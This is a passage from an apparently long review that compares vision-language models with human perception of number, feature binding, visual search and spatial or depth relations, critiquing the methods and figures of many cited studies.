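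The multiple-choice format also exaggerates how closely the models resemble people. For numbers above 50, all seven models gave answers that were too low on average, much as people underestimate large groups after a very brief look. But the only numbers above 50 in the test are 74 and 100. Since 100 is the largest option, every wrong answer for it is too low. For 74, ten of the eleven wrong options are too low, and a model that picked at random would answer 25 on average. Fu and colleagues also asked the question without options, which would have been a better test of underestimation, but they didn't score the replies because some were cut off before they reached a number.

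The choice of model had a far larger effect than the condition. Partial $\omega^2$, a measure of explained variance, was 0.325 for the model, 0.005 for the condition and 0.001 for the kind of object. Fu and colleagues attribute the effect of model choice to architecture, but the models also differ in size and training. InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B belong to the same family and use the same type of visual encoder, yet they scored 15.6% and 77.2%. The analysis also left out the number of objects, which had a large effect too.

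To find where the number is lost, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the models, using the images of plain coloured dots. In strong and weak models alike, the probes could read the number both in early layers of the visual encoder and at its end. In the later layers of the language model, they could still read it in the stronger models but did less well in the weaker ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how well they turn a quantity into an answer. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a related gap in a model that could compare numbers of Go stones even when it could never name those numbers.

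The probes may have picked up the total area of the dots rather than their number. All the dots in those images are the same size, so more dots always cover more of the canvas. One version of the probe used the average of all the patch vectors, which would reflect the covered area even if the model had no representation of number. Training a probe on these images and testing it on ones where the total dot area stays constant would help distinguish the two.

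Fu and colleagues also looked at how the language models represent numbers in text. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100 and reduced its internal activations to a single scale. In the four stronger models, the numbers fell nearly in order and were closer together towards the top, and a logarithmic curve fitted them better than a straight line ($R^2$ of 0.95 against 0.73). Some psychologists believe people represent number on a similar scale, with constant noise, which would also produce Weber's law. However, InternVL3-1B also had a fairly orderly scale and came last on the images, so a good scale doesn't guarantee good counting.

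### How the errors grow

Fu and colleagues did not test people, so the last two columns of this table are calculated from the formula for human estimates. They assume a person who glances at each picture, recognises one to four objects perfectly, estimates larger numbers with $w = 0.15$ and picks the nearest option. The other figures are averages for the four stronger models. Relative error includes correct answers, which count as zero.

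| Number of objects | Models: correct | Models: relative error | Glancing person: correct | Glancing person: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 to 18 | 86% | 4% | 80% | 6% |
| 29 to 100 | 52% | 17% | 83% | 6% |

With 5 to 18 objects, the models are about as accurate as a person who only glances at them. The calculation probably underestimates people here, since it has them choose the wrong option for a third of the groups of five, while Jevons misjudged only about 5% of such groups. With 29 or more objects, the models are much less accurate than a person. Even with $w = 0.2$, the person would be right 72% of the time.

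The person's relative error stays level, as Weber's law predicts. The models' relative error quadruples between the middle and the top of the range, so they aren't estimating as people do. They aren't counting accurately either, because their relative error would then fall. The models may count or recognise moderate numbers fairly well and, when that fails, have no good way of estimating, but the data can't show this.

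In the Padova scenes of solid objects, a person with $w = 0.15$ would be exactly right about 13% of the time and off by nearly 3 on average. Among larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more precise, with 80% exact answers, while GPT-5 was only slightly better, with 21%.

The same person, judging at a glance, would have an average error that grows by 0.12 with each additional object, about the middle of the models' range in these scenes. On photographs, the models' errors grew at least twice as fast as that. Photographs are also harder for people, so this doesn't prove that the models estimate worse than people do.

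Models and people can also make different errors even when their averages are similar. Human estimates spread around the true number, and nearby errors are the most common. Models sometimes give the same number for different quantities, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when it answered "five" for almost every larger set of circles it miscounted. Such an error can be large even when the model is usually accurate, and a user can't allow for it by adding a margin of 15 or 20%.

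### Size, density and appearance

A picture with more objects usually has more coloured area and less empty space, so a person or a model could seem to judge number while judging one of these instead. Burr and Ross tested this in people by changing the size of the dots. The effect of adaptation still depended on the number of dots, even when the dots people adapted to covered seven times as many pixels as the test dots. Their subjects could also compare the number of small squares with the number of rectangles four times as large without bias or loss of precision.

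Critics have argued that people adapt to texture density rather than number. Burr (2026), in *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?*, replies that the adaptation carries over between the senses, so that fast tapping or a rapid series of tones changes how many flashes people see. Burr helped discover the effect and so has a stake in this dispute. A simpler demonstration is that dots look fewer when lines join them in pairs, even though the lines add to the texture.

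Burr accepts that people rely on density instead of number when objects are packed too tightly to tell apart. In the centre of vision, this happens at about 2.3 dots per square degree. Above that density, the smallest difference people can detect grows with the square root of the number instead of in proportion to it.

NumerosityVLM tests models for similar effects. The table shows the share of correct answers in each condition.

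| Condition | What the images show | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Objects of one size, placed at random | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Size | Constant total area, so fewer objects are larger | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Space | An outline of constant length around the group, so more objects are denser | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Texture removed | Flat coloured silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
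| Shape removed | Coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Colour removed | Grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

Crowding the objects together made no significant difference, and holding their total area constant did not make the models do worse. Like people, then, the models don't seem to rely much on total area. But when total area is constant, the size of any one object becomes a clue to the number, since a single object is 500 pixels wide and each of a hundred is only 50. The weaker models gained 12 points in this condition, which could be due to either this clue or the larger objects.

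The silhouette results are harder to interpret. Removing the texture lowered the stronger models' accuracy by nearly six points, yet replacing the silhouettes with plain dots brought it back to the baseline. Perhaps silhouettes of butterflies and people are unfamiliar to the models.

These results aren't directly comparable with the human ones. Burr and Ross measured how many dots looked equal to a fixed number, which reveals a consistent bias even in someone whose answers vary a lot. Fu and colleagues measured how often a model chose the right option, and with options so far apart, a bias of 10% might not change the choice.

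### The role of time

People take longer when a count is harder. Trick and Pylyshyn's figures imply that a person would take about 1.4 to 2.2 seconds to count the list of nine files, with the first four taking up to 0.4 seconds in total. A model that answers straight away does about the same amount of computing whether a picture shows three objects or thirty, because the picture has the same number of patches. To do more computing on a harder picture, it has to write out reasoning first or use a tool to look again.

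Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, tested people and models from early 2025 on the same pictures of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or heavily overlapping, and either all one colour or each a different colour. People slowed down when the shapes overlapped and became only slightly less accurate. The models' accuracy fell sharply. Giving each overlapping shape its own colour helped the models, as Budny and colleagues had predicted, since a model can then list the red shape, the blue shape and so on in its written reasoning. (Earlier work by Campbell and others had linked models' difficulties to feature binding.)

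Budny and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.97 between people's response times and the models' accuracy, and they suggest that both reflect how much step-by-step looking a picture requires. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because response times rise steadily from one object to eight while the models' accuracy falls, and any two quantities that move this way will correlate strongly, whatever the cause. The results for overlapping shapes are better evidence, because the difficulty changed while the number of objects stayed the same.

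A model's response time can't substitute for a person's because it depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is. The amount of text the model writes before answering is a closer match, but a model can write at length without getting more information from the image.

Exact scores raise a similar problem, since a person's score depends on how long they are allowed to look. Someone who glances at 50 dots will name the exact number about one time in twenty, while someone who can point at each dot will nearly always get it right or miss by one. A claim that a model counts better or worse than people means little unless we know how long the people could look.

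Comparing the errors of people and models also requires measuring both in the same unit. *Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) added up to 10 dots to a cloud of 10, 100 or 1,000 and asked how many were new. It reports average logarithmic errors of 4.0 to 5.5 for people and about 1 for most models, and concludes that its own fine-tuned models did better than people. If the logarithm is to base 2, as is usual for this measure, an error of 4.0 corresponds to a miss of about 16. The human errors were probably percentages, since a miss of 16 dots makes little sense when at most 10 were added.

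## Do models attach the right features to the right object?

Leading models of 2024 could always tell whether a picture contained a green circle among red ones, but they often failed when they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. By mid-2026 the best models rarely made this error, at least with up to 32 letters. People make similar errors when they judge a crowded picture in a hurry, and some researchers think the cause is the same, but the evidence is mixed.

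### Searching for one feature or for a combination

Different groups of cells in the brain respond to colour, movement and the tilt of edges. When a person sees a red square and a blue circle, the brain has to work out which colour belongs to which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register simple features across the whole scene at once. They suggested that people then attend to one location at a time, which joins the features there into an object.

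In their first experiment, six people searched cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, mostly brown Ts and green Xs. Half the cards contained a target. When the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts, search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at about 60 milliseconds per letter checked. When the target was either a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only 3.1 milliseconds on average to a successful search, so finding the target among 30 letters took less than a tenth of a second longer than finding it alone.

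The cards without a target support the same explanation. Someone who checks letters one by one must check them all before answering "no", but finds a target after checking about half of them on average, so search time should rise half as steeply with the number of letters on cards with a green T as on cards without one. The actual ratio was 0.43.

The main revision of this theory is Guided Search, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues proposed in 1989 and Wolfe updated in 2021. In this theory, the visual system guides attention by ranking places by how well their simple features match the target, how much they stand out, and what the person knows about such scenes. Someone looking for red-flagged drafts in the nine-file list would go straight to the three red flags and check only those rows. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) takes human search times from a data set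 that Wolfe's laboratory published in 2010. When people searched for a combination of features, each extra item added 9.2 milliseconds if the target was there and 25.7 if it wasn't, much less than if they had checked every item at 60 milliseconds each.

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of guidance among 1,250 people who searched pictures for a yellow square. People found the search easier when the other objects were yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles than when they were only yellow circles and blue squares, even though the blue circles made the picture more varied. A person who ignores everything blue has fewer objects left to check in the more varied picture. With 128 objects, that picture has 43 yellow ones, including the target, compared with 65 in the other.

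### Illusory conjunctions

If attention joins features into objects, people who can't attend to each object should sometimes join features wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, give the example of a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase, which someone might see as a green rose with grey leaves in a red vase. To produce such errors, they briefly showed people coloured shapes or letters and gave them another task to do first.

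*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of these experiments. People saw three coloured letters with black digits on either side. They reported the digits, then said whether a target, such as a red N, had been there. They wrongly reported a red N 35% of the time when the display contained a green N and a red X, and 22% of the time when it contained a green N but no red. The 22% reflects misjudged colours and guesses, so the difference of 13 points is a rough estimate of how often people gave the N the colour of the X. When the target was present, they recognised it only 68% of the time.

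Prinzmetal's own experiments show that grouping matters too. People saw rows of circles for about 80 milliseconds and looked for a plus sign. They reported one that wasn't there 18.5% of the time when one circle contained a vertical line and another a horizontal one, but 6% of the time when both lines pointed the same way. The error was more common when the two lines were in the same row (22%) than in different rows (15%), even though they were equally far apart.

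It is less certain that inattention causes these errors. Treisman and Schmidt found that the errors disappeared when people no longer had to report the digits. But Navon and Ehrlich (1995) point out in *Illusory conjunctions* that this comparison also changed how long people saw the display, how well they knew where to look and how soon they answered.

Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that when people attach a feature to the wrong object, most reported cases come from crowding, in which objects close together away from the centre of vision interfere with each other. Crowding causes these errors even when people have 15 seconds to look and no other task. In a smaller group of cases, the objects are too far apart for crowding, and the errors do seem to require a brief display and a competing task. Henderson and McClelland found that errors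 in this smaller group became less common but didn't vanish when people reported the letter before the digits, so memory lapses can't explain all of them.

### Tests of models up to 2024

Early tests of binding used captions. Each item in Winoground (2022) has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and the model has to match them. Many models of the time did little better than chance. ARO (2023) tests on a larger scale whether models detect when a caption swaps the properties of two objects or reverses a relation. Both tests were aimed mainly at models that score how well a caption fits a picture, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

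In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) applied methods from psychology to models that write answers. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on search, counting, scene description and visual analogies.

For the search tests, Campbell and colleagues made flat drawings and computer-generated 3D scenes with 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the pictures also contained a target. All four models detected a single green circle among red ones with perfect accuracy, regardless of the number of red circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the number of objects increased.

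This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining features, because the easy task required only colour, while the hard one also required telling small letters apart. Zhang and colleagues later tested shape separately in three small Google models. The models could usually find a yellow square among yellow circles, but they did much worse when the picture also contained blue squares. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in combining colour and shape.

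In the counting test, the models did well with one to five objects and much worse with six or more. This limit is close to the number of objects people can recognise at a glance without counting, which is called subitizing. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike. Four image generators had a similar limit when Campbell and colleagues asked them to produce images with a specific number of animals or foods.

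Campbell and colleagues attribute the counting errors to interference between objects that share features. But swapping colours or shapes between identical objects changes nothing, so it can't explain why models miscount them. The model must instead lose track of which object is where. There is also a simpler explanation for why models count varied objects more accurately. The prompt told them to describe each object before giving the total, and distinct objects are easier to list, as with the coloured shapes that Budny and colleagues used.

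### Feature triplets

In scene description, the most direct of the four tests, the models had to list the colour and shape of every object in a picture of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each picture, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one.

Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The green triangle shares its colour with the X and its shape with the yellow triangle. If a model swaps the colours of the X and the yellow triangle, it reports two green triangles and a yellow X, which isn't in the picture.

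The same exchange could happen without the green triangle, but a triplet is worse than a pair, possibly because shared features leave more ways to combine the same colours and shapes. If a model knows that a picture contains green, yellow, an X and a triangle in two different objects, the objects must be either a green X and a yellow triangle or a yellow X and a green triangle. Choosing between these pairs takes one bit of information. With three different objects, any one of the four possible combinations of colour and shape could be missing, so the choice takes two bits.

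The models made more errors when a picture contained more triplets, and also when it contained more objects. Campbell and colleagues varied the range of colours and shapes so that pictures with the same number of objects could have different numbers of triplets. But their score counts every difference between the model's list and the correct one, including missing objects and swapped colours. Pictures with many triplets also have many similar objects, which a model might overlook or list twice. The results fit the binding explanation. A better test would compare wrong features that appear elsewhere in the picture with wrong features that appear nowhere in it, as Treisman and Schmidt did.

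In the analogy test, the models had to decide which of two pairs of objects had the same relations as a third pair, for example the same shape but different colours. Campbell and colleagues showed the three pairs either in one image or in three separate ones. With separate images, GPT-4V's accuracy at naming all the features rose from 85% to 100%, and GPT-4o's accuracy at naming relations rose from 88% to 98%. Since the objects were the same, much of the difficulty must have come from showing them in one image. Gemini, by contrast, named all the features correctly in both conditions but solved only 56% to 60% of the analogies, so its problem was evidently with the reasoning.

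Huang and colleagues cite the same kind of error with a grid of patterns on a screen. A model asked to describe one block of the grid combined parts of two neighbouring blocks and reported "a triangle with an X inside".

### The price of reusing features

Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors result from an efficient way of representing the world. A system could have a separate code for every combination of features, such as red square or green circle. Eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 codes, and adding eight sizes would raise the number to 512. If the system instead reuses one code for each feature, it needs only 16 codes, or 24 with sizes. Reuse also helps the system generalise, because what it learns about red triangles can apply to other red things. But when several objects are present at once, their codes overlap, and the system needs another way to record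 which features go together.

They conclude from this that binding errors are evidence that models reuse features, since separate codes for each combination wouldn't interfere. But the errors alone don't establish this, because a system with separate codes could also confuse a green L with a green T if its codes were noisy and similar objects had similar codes. Haputhanthri and colleagues found better evidence inside a model. They showed it pictures for a search task in which some distractors shared a feature with the target and others shared none, and the model's attention went mainly to those that shared one.

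The argument also implies that extra training on pictures with many objects would reduce binding errors only by making models generalise less well. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, trained GPT-4o to find a 2 among 5s, or the reverse, using pictures with up to 49 distractors. The model improved on pictures in that range and on pictures with 50 to 99 distractors. But adding more of the same digits is a mild test of generalisation, so the prediction could still hold for new shapes or colours.

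### Likeness to hurried human vision

Campbell and colleagues describe the models' failures as strikingly similar to those of people who have no time to attend to each object. But they did not test people on the search pictures, and they prompted the models to describe each shape before answering, so the models could go through the objects one by one in writing. Only the encoder's processing of the image resembles a glance, because it happens once.

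Burden and colleagues compared people and models more directly, asking both which quarter of a picture contained a target digit. They gave 90 people a limited time to look, for example 1.5 seconds, so that people would make errors too. When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. When the target could be found only by its shape, or by shape and colour together, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as distractors were added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a much smaller gap between colour and shape, and Llama 3.2 did poorly throughout. GPT-4o thus behaved much like a hurried person, but not all vision-language models do.

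Zhang and colleagues showed people and models the same pictures of 4 to 256 objects. Across 18 kinds of picture, the error rates of people and models had a correlation of 0.82. The pictures ranged by design from very easy to very hard, so a high correlation was likely even if people and models searched in different ways. Some details differed sharply:

- The additional blue circles that helped people made the task harder for the models, which evidently didn't narrow the search to yellow objects.
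- People took longer to decide that a target was absent in all but the easiest searches, and they were more accurate when it was. The models tended to fall back on one answer, and which one depended on the kind of picture.

In pictures of 256 objects that mixed yellow circles and blue squares, the models wrongly reported a yellow square more than half the time. They seldom did so when all the objects were yellow circles or all were blue squares. This looks like an illusory conjunction, and the comparison between mixed and uniform pictures is close to Treisman and Schmidt's. But when the pictures also contained textured yellow squares and the target was a plain yellow square, the models made almost no false reports in the three-dimensional version and instead missed up to 79% of the real targets. If features recombined freely, false reports should have been at least as common with the textured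 squares as without them. A habit of answering "present" or "absent" when a picture is too complex explains both results more easily.

*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* reports that simpler models often answered that a target was absent, and so scored well on pictures without one. Similarly, a monitor that answered "none" whenever a list was too crowded would miss any red-flagged draft in that list.

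### Repeats on models of 2026

In June 2026, Wick repeated the search test with newer models, which searched for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Every model scored perfectly when the distractors were all black Ts. The table shows accuracy on the harder task, with mixed distractors and 32 letters, from 50 pictures per model.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 90% |
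| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Almost all the errors were misses. Since half the pictures contained a target, GPT-4o must have answered "no" to nearly every picture of this size. Illusory conjunctions would produce the opposite error, because a model that joined the red of an L to the shape of a black T would report red Ts that weren't there.

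The newer models' success doesn't seem to depend on writing out a check of each letter. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens per picture. It also found a black T among up to 31 black Ls without error, using three or four tokens. Campbell and colleagues suggested that models would need some form of step-by-step attention or a new design to overcome the binding problem. For displays of this size, improving the existing kind of model seems to be enough, though Anthropic doesn't publish Opus 4.8's design.

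GPT-5.5 writes more reasoning tokens when a search is harder, and Wick uses their number as a substitute for response time. In the search for a red T, each extra letter added about 5.0 tokens when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. People take longer when the target is absent, so Wick concludes that the models don't search the whole display before answering "no". But in the search for a black T among black Ls, each extra letter added 12.5 tokens when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present. The ratio of about 3.3 is close to the human ratio of 2.8, so whether GPT-5.5 reverses the human pattern depends on the task.

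Opus 4.8 also did poorly at checking for a tilted bar among vertical ones, which people spot at once. When shown only vertical bars, it wrongly said there was a tilted one about half the time (it was right on 51 of 100 pictures). GPT-5.5 made no errors on these pictures but used far more tokens on them than on the reverse task, looking for a vertical bar among tilted ones. The questions for the two tasks were also worded differently, which might explain part of the difference.

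Opus 4.8 correctly counted the Ts among distractor Ls in 96.7% of pictures, and GPT-5.5 did so in 99.3%. Wick presents this as better than people would do, but tested no people and used no more than four Ts in any picture. Wick also didn't repeat the scene-description test, so these results don't show how often a 2026 model would give one object's colour to another when it has to list all the objects.

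### How much binding information an encoder holds

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the encoder failed to record which features go together or the language model failed to use the record. Huang and colleagues measured the first possibility directly. Part of the binding information $I(O;Z)$, which a representation $Z$ holds about the object code $O$, comes merely from knowing the feature code $F$. They therefore also define a stricter version that subtracts this part:

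$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

Dividing either quantity by the uncertainty there was to begin with gives a percentage. At 100%, the representation settles completely which objects are present.

To estimate these quantities, Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict from $Z$ whether each possible object is in the picture. A probe goes through the possible objects in order, and for each one it also receives the correct answers for the earlier ones. Its average error, measured as cross-entropy, is

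$$\mathcal{L} = H(O \mid Z) + D(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the gap between the true probabilities $p$ and the probe's predictions $q$. The gap can't be negative, so an imperfect probe makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is. Subtracting $\mathcal{L}$ from $H(O)$ therefore gives a cautious estimate of the binding information.

The main experiment used pictures with 18 objects each, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Every picture had six colours and six shapes, so many objects shared a colour or shape. The object code had 39.9 bits of uncertainty, and the features accounted for only 7.0 of them. The encoder was DINOv2-Large, which learned from images without captions. Like many encoders, it produces a vector for each image patch, called a spatial token, and one summary token for the whole image.

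| Representation | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Spatial tokens | Attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

Even a deep network probe recovers less than half of the binding information from the summary token. A linear probe recovers the features but almost nothing about how they are bound. A quadratic probe, which can multiply elements of the vector, does nearly as well as the deep network, and it loses only 2.4 bits when all red objects share one set of weights and all squares another. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the token encodes much of an object as a product of its colour and its shape. Anyone who used only a linear probe on this token would wrongly conclude that the encoder hardly binds features at all.

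The spatial tokens hold nearly all the information about which features belong together. The probe for them learns a separate weighting of the patches for each possible object, and when that object is present, the highest weight almost always falls on one of its patches. This is not very surprising, because the objects don't overlap, so a patch on a red square already marks a place where that colour and shape occur together. The result still fits Treisman and Gelade's idea that selecting a location solves the binding problem.

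Occlusion makes binding harder. In computer-generated scenes of solid objects, the stricter measure fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that objects hid more of one another. With seven colours and seven shapes, increasing the input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels a side raised a CLIP encoder's score from 47.7% to 56.4%. These figures come from the summary token combined with an average of the spatial tokens, so they probably understate the information a language model receives.

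Most vision-language models pass the spatial tokens to the language model, so information about which colour goes with which shape should usually reach it. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe can find information the model never uses. If other encoders resemble DINOv2, many binding errors in simple, uncluttered pictures must arise after the encoder.

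## How well do models judge where things are?

The best models of late 2026 usually identify correctly which of two objects is further left or nearer the camera. They are less reliable when a picture suggests the wrong layout, when they must give a distance in metres, and when they must work out how a scene would look from another viewpoint. Tasks on a flat screen mostly require the judgments they are good at.

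Questions about position call for four kinds of judgment. Coarse relations in the picture, such as "left of" and "above", depend only on where two things appear in the image. Relations in depth, such as "nearer", depend on how far each thing is from the camera. A measured distance is a number, such as 1.4 metres from a chair to a door. Relations from another viewpoint depend on where someone else is and which way they face. If a person in a photograph faces the camera, a cup to the left of them in the image is on their right.

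### Left, right, above and below

People need attention to make even the simplest spatial judgments. In 1994 the psychologist Gordon Logan had people search for a pair of marks in one arrangement, such as a dash above a plus, among pairs in the opposite arrangement. Search times rose steeply with the number of pairs, as they did in Treisman and Gelade's search for a green T. In 2012 Steven Franconeri and colleagues found signs that people shift attention between objects even when there are only two. The list of nine files has 36 pairs of rows, so nobody takes in all their relations at a glance.

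Vision-language models in 2023 were poor at judging spatial relations. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed pairs of household objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right. For each picture, a model had to pick the right caption from four that differed only in the preposition. The best of 18 models chose correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People scored 100% on a sample. The same model came close to human scores on a popular test that uses everyday photographs, where a model can often guess the answer because objects are usually in familiar positions, such as mugs on tables.

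Kamath and colleagues blamed the captions that models learn from. In LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned images, only 0.2% of captions contained a spatial preposition such as "under" or "left of". Caption writers leave out what is obvious, and "left" can mean the viewer's left or that of a person in the picture. Some prepositions can be predicted without the image, as in "a house above water". Consistent with this explanation, four models that always picked the right colour from four captions picked the right preposition only 31% of the time. But giving captions with prepositions more weight, or training the models further on spatial examples, helped little, so the rarity of these words is probably only part of the cause.

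Leading models now do far better. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (Ropedia Research Team, 2026) tested models on 500 questions about 20 real places that the team had scanned in three dimensions. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 92.8% of the questions about relative position. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from 2025, scored 90.4%, so the ability isn't new or limited to the most expensive models.

A harder test asks models about a scene they have not seen. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a photograph of a tabletop, described how an object would move, and asked where things would be afterwards. GPT-6 Astra answered 95.0% of the left-or-right questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for people. At its highest reasoning effort, it beat people in all seven categories. Software generated the answer key from robot videos, so some of the people's apparent errors may be mistakes in the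 key.

The models did slightly better when they could see the result of the move, GPT-6 Astra by 3.1 percentage points and Claude Fable 5.1 by 5.0. This supports having a screen agent take a new screenshot after each click instead of predicting what the click did.

Smaller models still struggle. On the same left-or-right questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.2%, about the same as guessing. Some larger models handle some directions better than others. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 was right on 76% of "left of" items, 83% of "right of" items and 93% of "in front of" items. *SpatialChain* suggests that a model can more easily guess "in front of" from how people usually describe things, while telling left from right requires using the image.

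### Changes in the wording

A model that can tell where two objects are should give consistent answers however the question is worded. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, using TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. They took all 4,032 pictures that show two objects side by side, such as a blender and a cupcake, and asked models about each picture in eight ways.

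Khemlani and colleagues tested three small open models. One of them, Llama 3.2, was right 98% of the time when asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, but only 26% of the time when it had to fill in both blanks in "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]". The second task also requires naming the objects, but the model could name nearly all of them when they were shown alone. It also scored 96% on the same sentence when the scene was described in words instead of shown. The model could therefore handle the sentence format and the picture separately, but usually failed when it had to combine them.

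In true-or-false questions, the three models correctly judged about 88% of the true statements and 66% of the false ones. Most of that difference comes from InstructBLIP, the weakest of the three, which accepted most false statements. The other two together correctly judged about 96% of the true statements and 88% of the false ones. A monitor with this bias would be more likely to approve a wrong arrangement than to reject a right one. All three models did worse than guessing when they had to choose a statement that was *not* true.

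Adding an answer option can also change the result. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on simple pictures of two objects, such as a sphere and a cube. In some cases, a model always answered correctly when choosing between "left" and "right", but switched to "behind" when that was added as a third option. The order of the options made no difference.

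To study the effect, Ma and colleagues selected 55 cases in which accuracy fell from 100% to 20% or less. In these cases, adding a spatial word to the options lowered accuracy by 97.8 points on average, while adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" lowered it by 16.7 points. Because they chose the cases for their large drops, the 97.8-point average shows how large the effect can get rather than its usual size. The comparison with "violin" is more informative, since both words add one option. In 97.7% of the errors made after a spatial word was added, the model chose that word.

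Ma and colleagues conclude that the bias arises in the language model, because a probe could still read the correct relation from its activations when the answer was wrong. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, had found that spatial information was already weak in the image encoder's output in other, mostly older models. But their probes used the average of all the patch vectors, which blurs information about which object is where.

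All nine models that Ma and colleagues tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of this bias in the leading models is unknown. The wording of a monitor's instructions is still a practical concern. For example, "Is the file in the left or the right list?" and "Is the file in the left list, in the right list or behind the dialog box?" could get different answers about the same screenshot.

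### When the picture misleads about depth

Objects that look taller in a photograph usually are taller, and objects lower in the frame are usually nearer. A model can therefore usually answer questions about depth correctly from these cues, without working out the three-dimensional layout of the scene. A high score on ordinary photographs can't show which method the model used. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) distinguishes the two by using scenes in which the cues lead to the wrong answer exactly half the time.

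Each scene shows four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor, all in different colours. The model has to say whether a statement about the objects is true. The statements cover five relations: one object is closer to the camera than another, is taller than another, touches another, stands between two others, or would fit through the gap between two others. For each relation, Dan defined a cue visible in the flat picture.

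For "fits", the cue compares widths in pixels. In one scene, a pink cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, but the cube looks too wide only because it is nearer the camera. On the floor, the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so it fits. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it didn't fit, but all answered correctly when given a map of the scene from above.

Dan's main measure is the shortcut gap,

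$$g = P(M = Y \mid H = Y) - P(M = Y \mid H \neq Y),$$

where $Y$ is the truth, $H$ the answer that the cue suggests and $M$ the model's answer. A model that only followed the cue would have a gap of 100 points and an accuracy of 50%. The table shows results for the 600 items of medium difficulty, with the models at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Correct when the cue is right | Correct when the cue is wrong | Gap in points | Gap without "touching" and "between" | Gap when given floor coordinates |
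|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 75% | 21 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 61% | 35 | 27 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 69% | 25 | 21 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 was right on 96.0% of the items where the picture agreed with the scene and 61.0% of those where it didn't. The fifth column leaves out two relations that are less fair tests. When two objects touched and the cue was wrong, a third object always hid the point of contact. The false "between" statements on which the cue was wrong were also the closest to Dan's cut-off for the word. "Closer" has the opposite problem, because the object lower in the frame was always nearer. The models showed no gap on "closer", but that only means they didn't judge distance by how large an object looked.

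The best evidence comes from statements using "fits". When the cue was wrong, GPT-5.5 was right on 33% of these statements, which is worse than chance. Gaps of 24 points for Opus 5.5, 29 for Gemini and 56 for GPT-5.5 remained after controlling for clutter, hidden surfaces and other sources of difficulty. More reasoning helped but did not solve the problem. At high effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 33% to 57%, and the gap for Opus 5.5 fell from 32 points to 10.

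The two ways the cue can be wrong are not equally hard. An object that looks narrow enough but doesn't fit is farther away than the gap, so a model only has to allow for distance. Opus 5.5 was right on 83% of these items, GPT-5.5 on 47% and Gemini on 43%. When an object looks too wide but does fit, the gap usually extends away from the camera, so perspective makes it look narrower. Opus 5.5 was right on 53% of those items, GPT-5.5 on 20% and Gemini on 57%. Each type had only 30 items, so small differences mean little.

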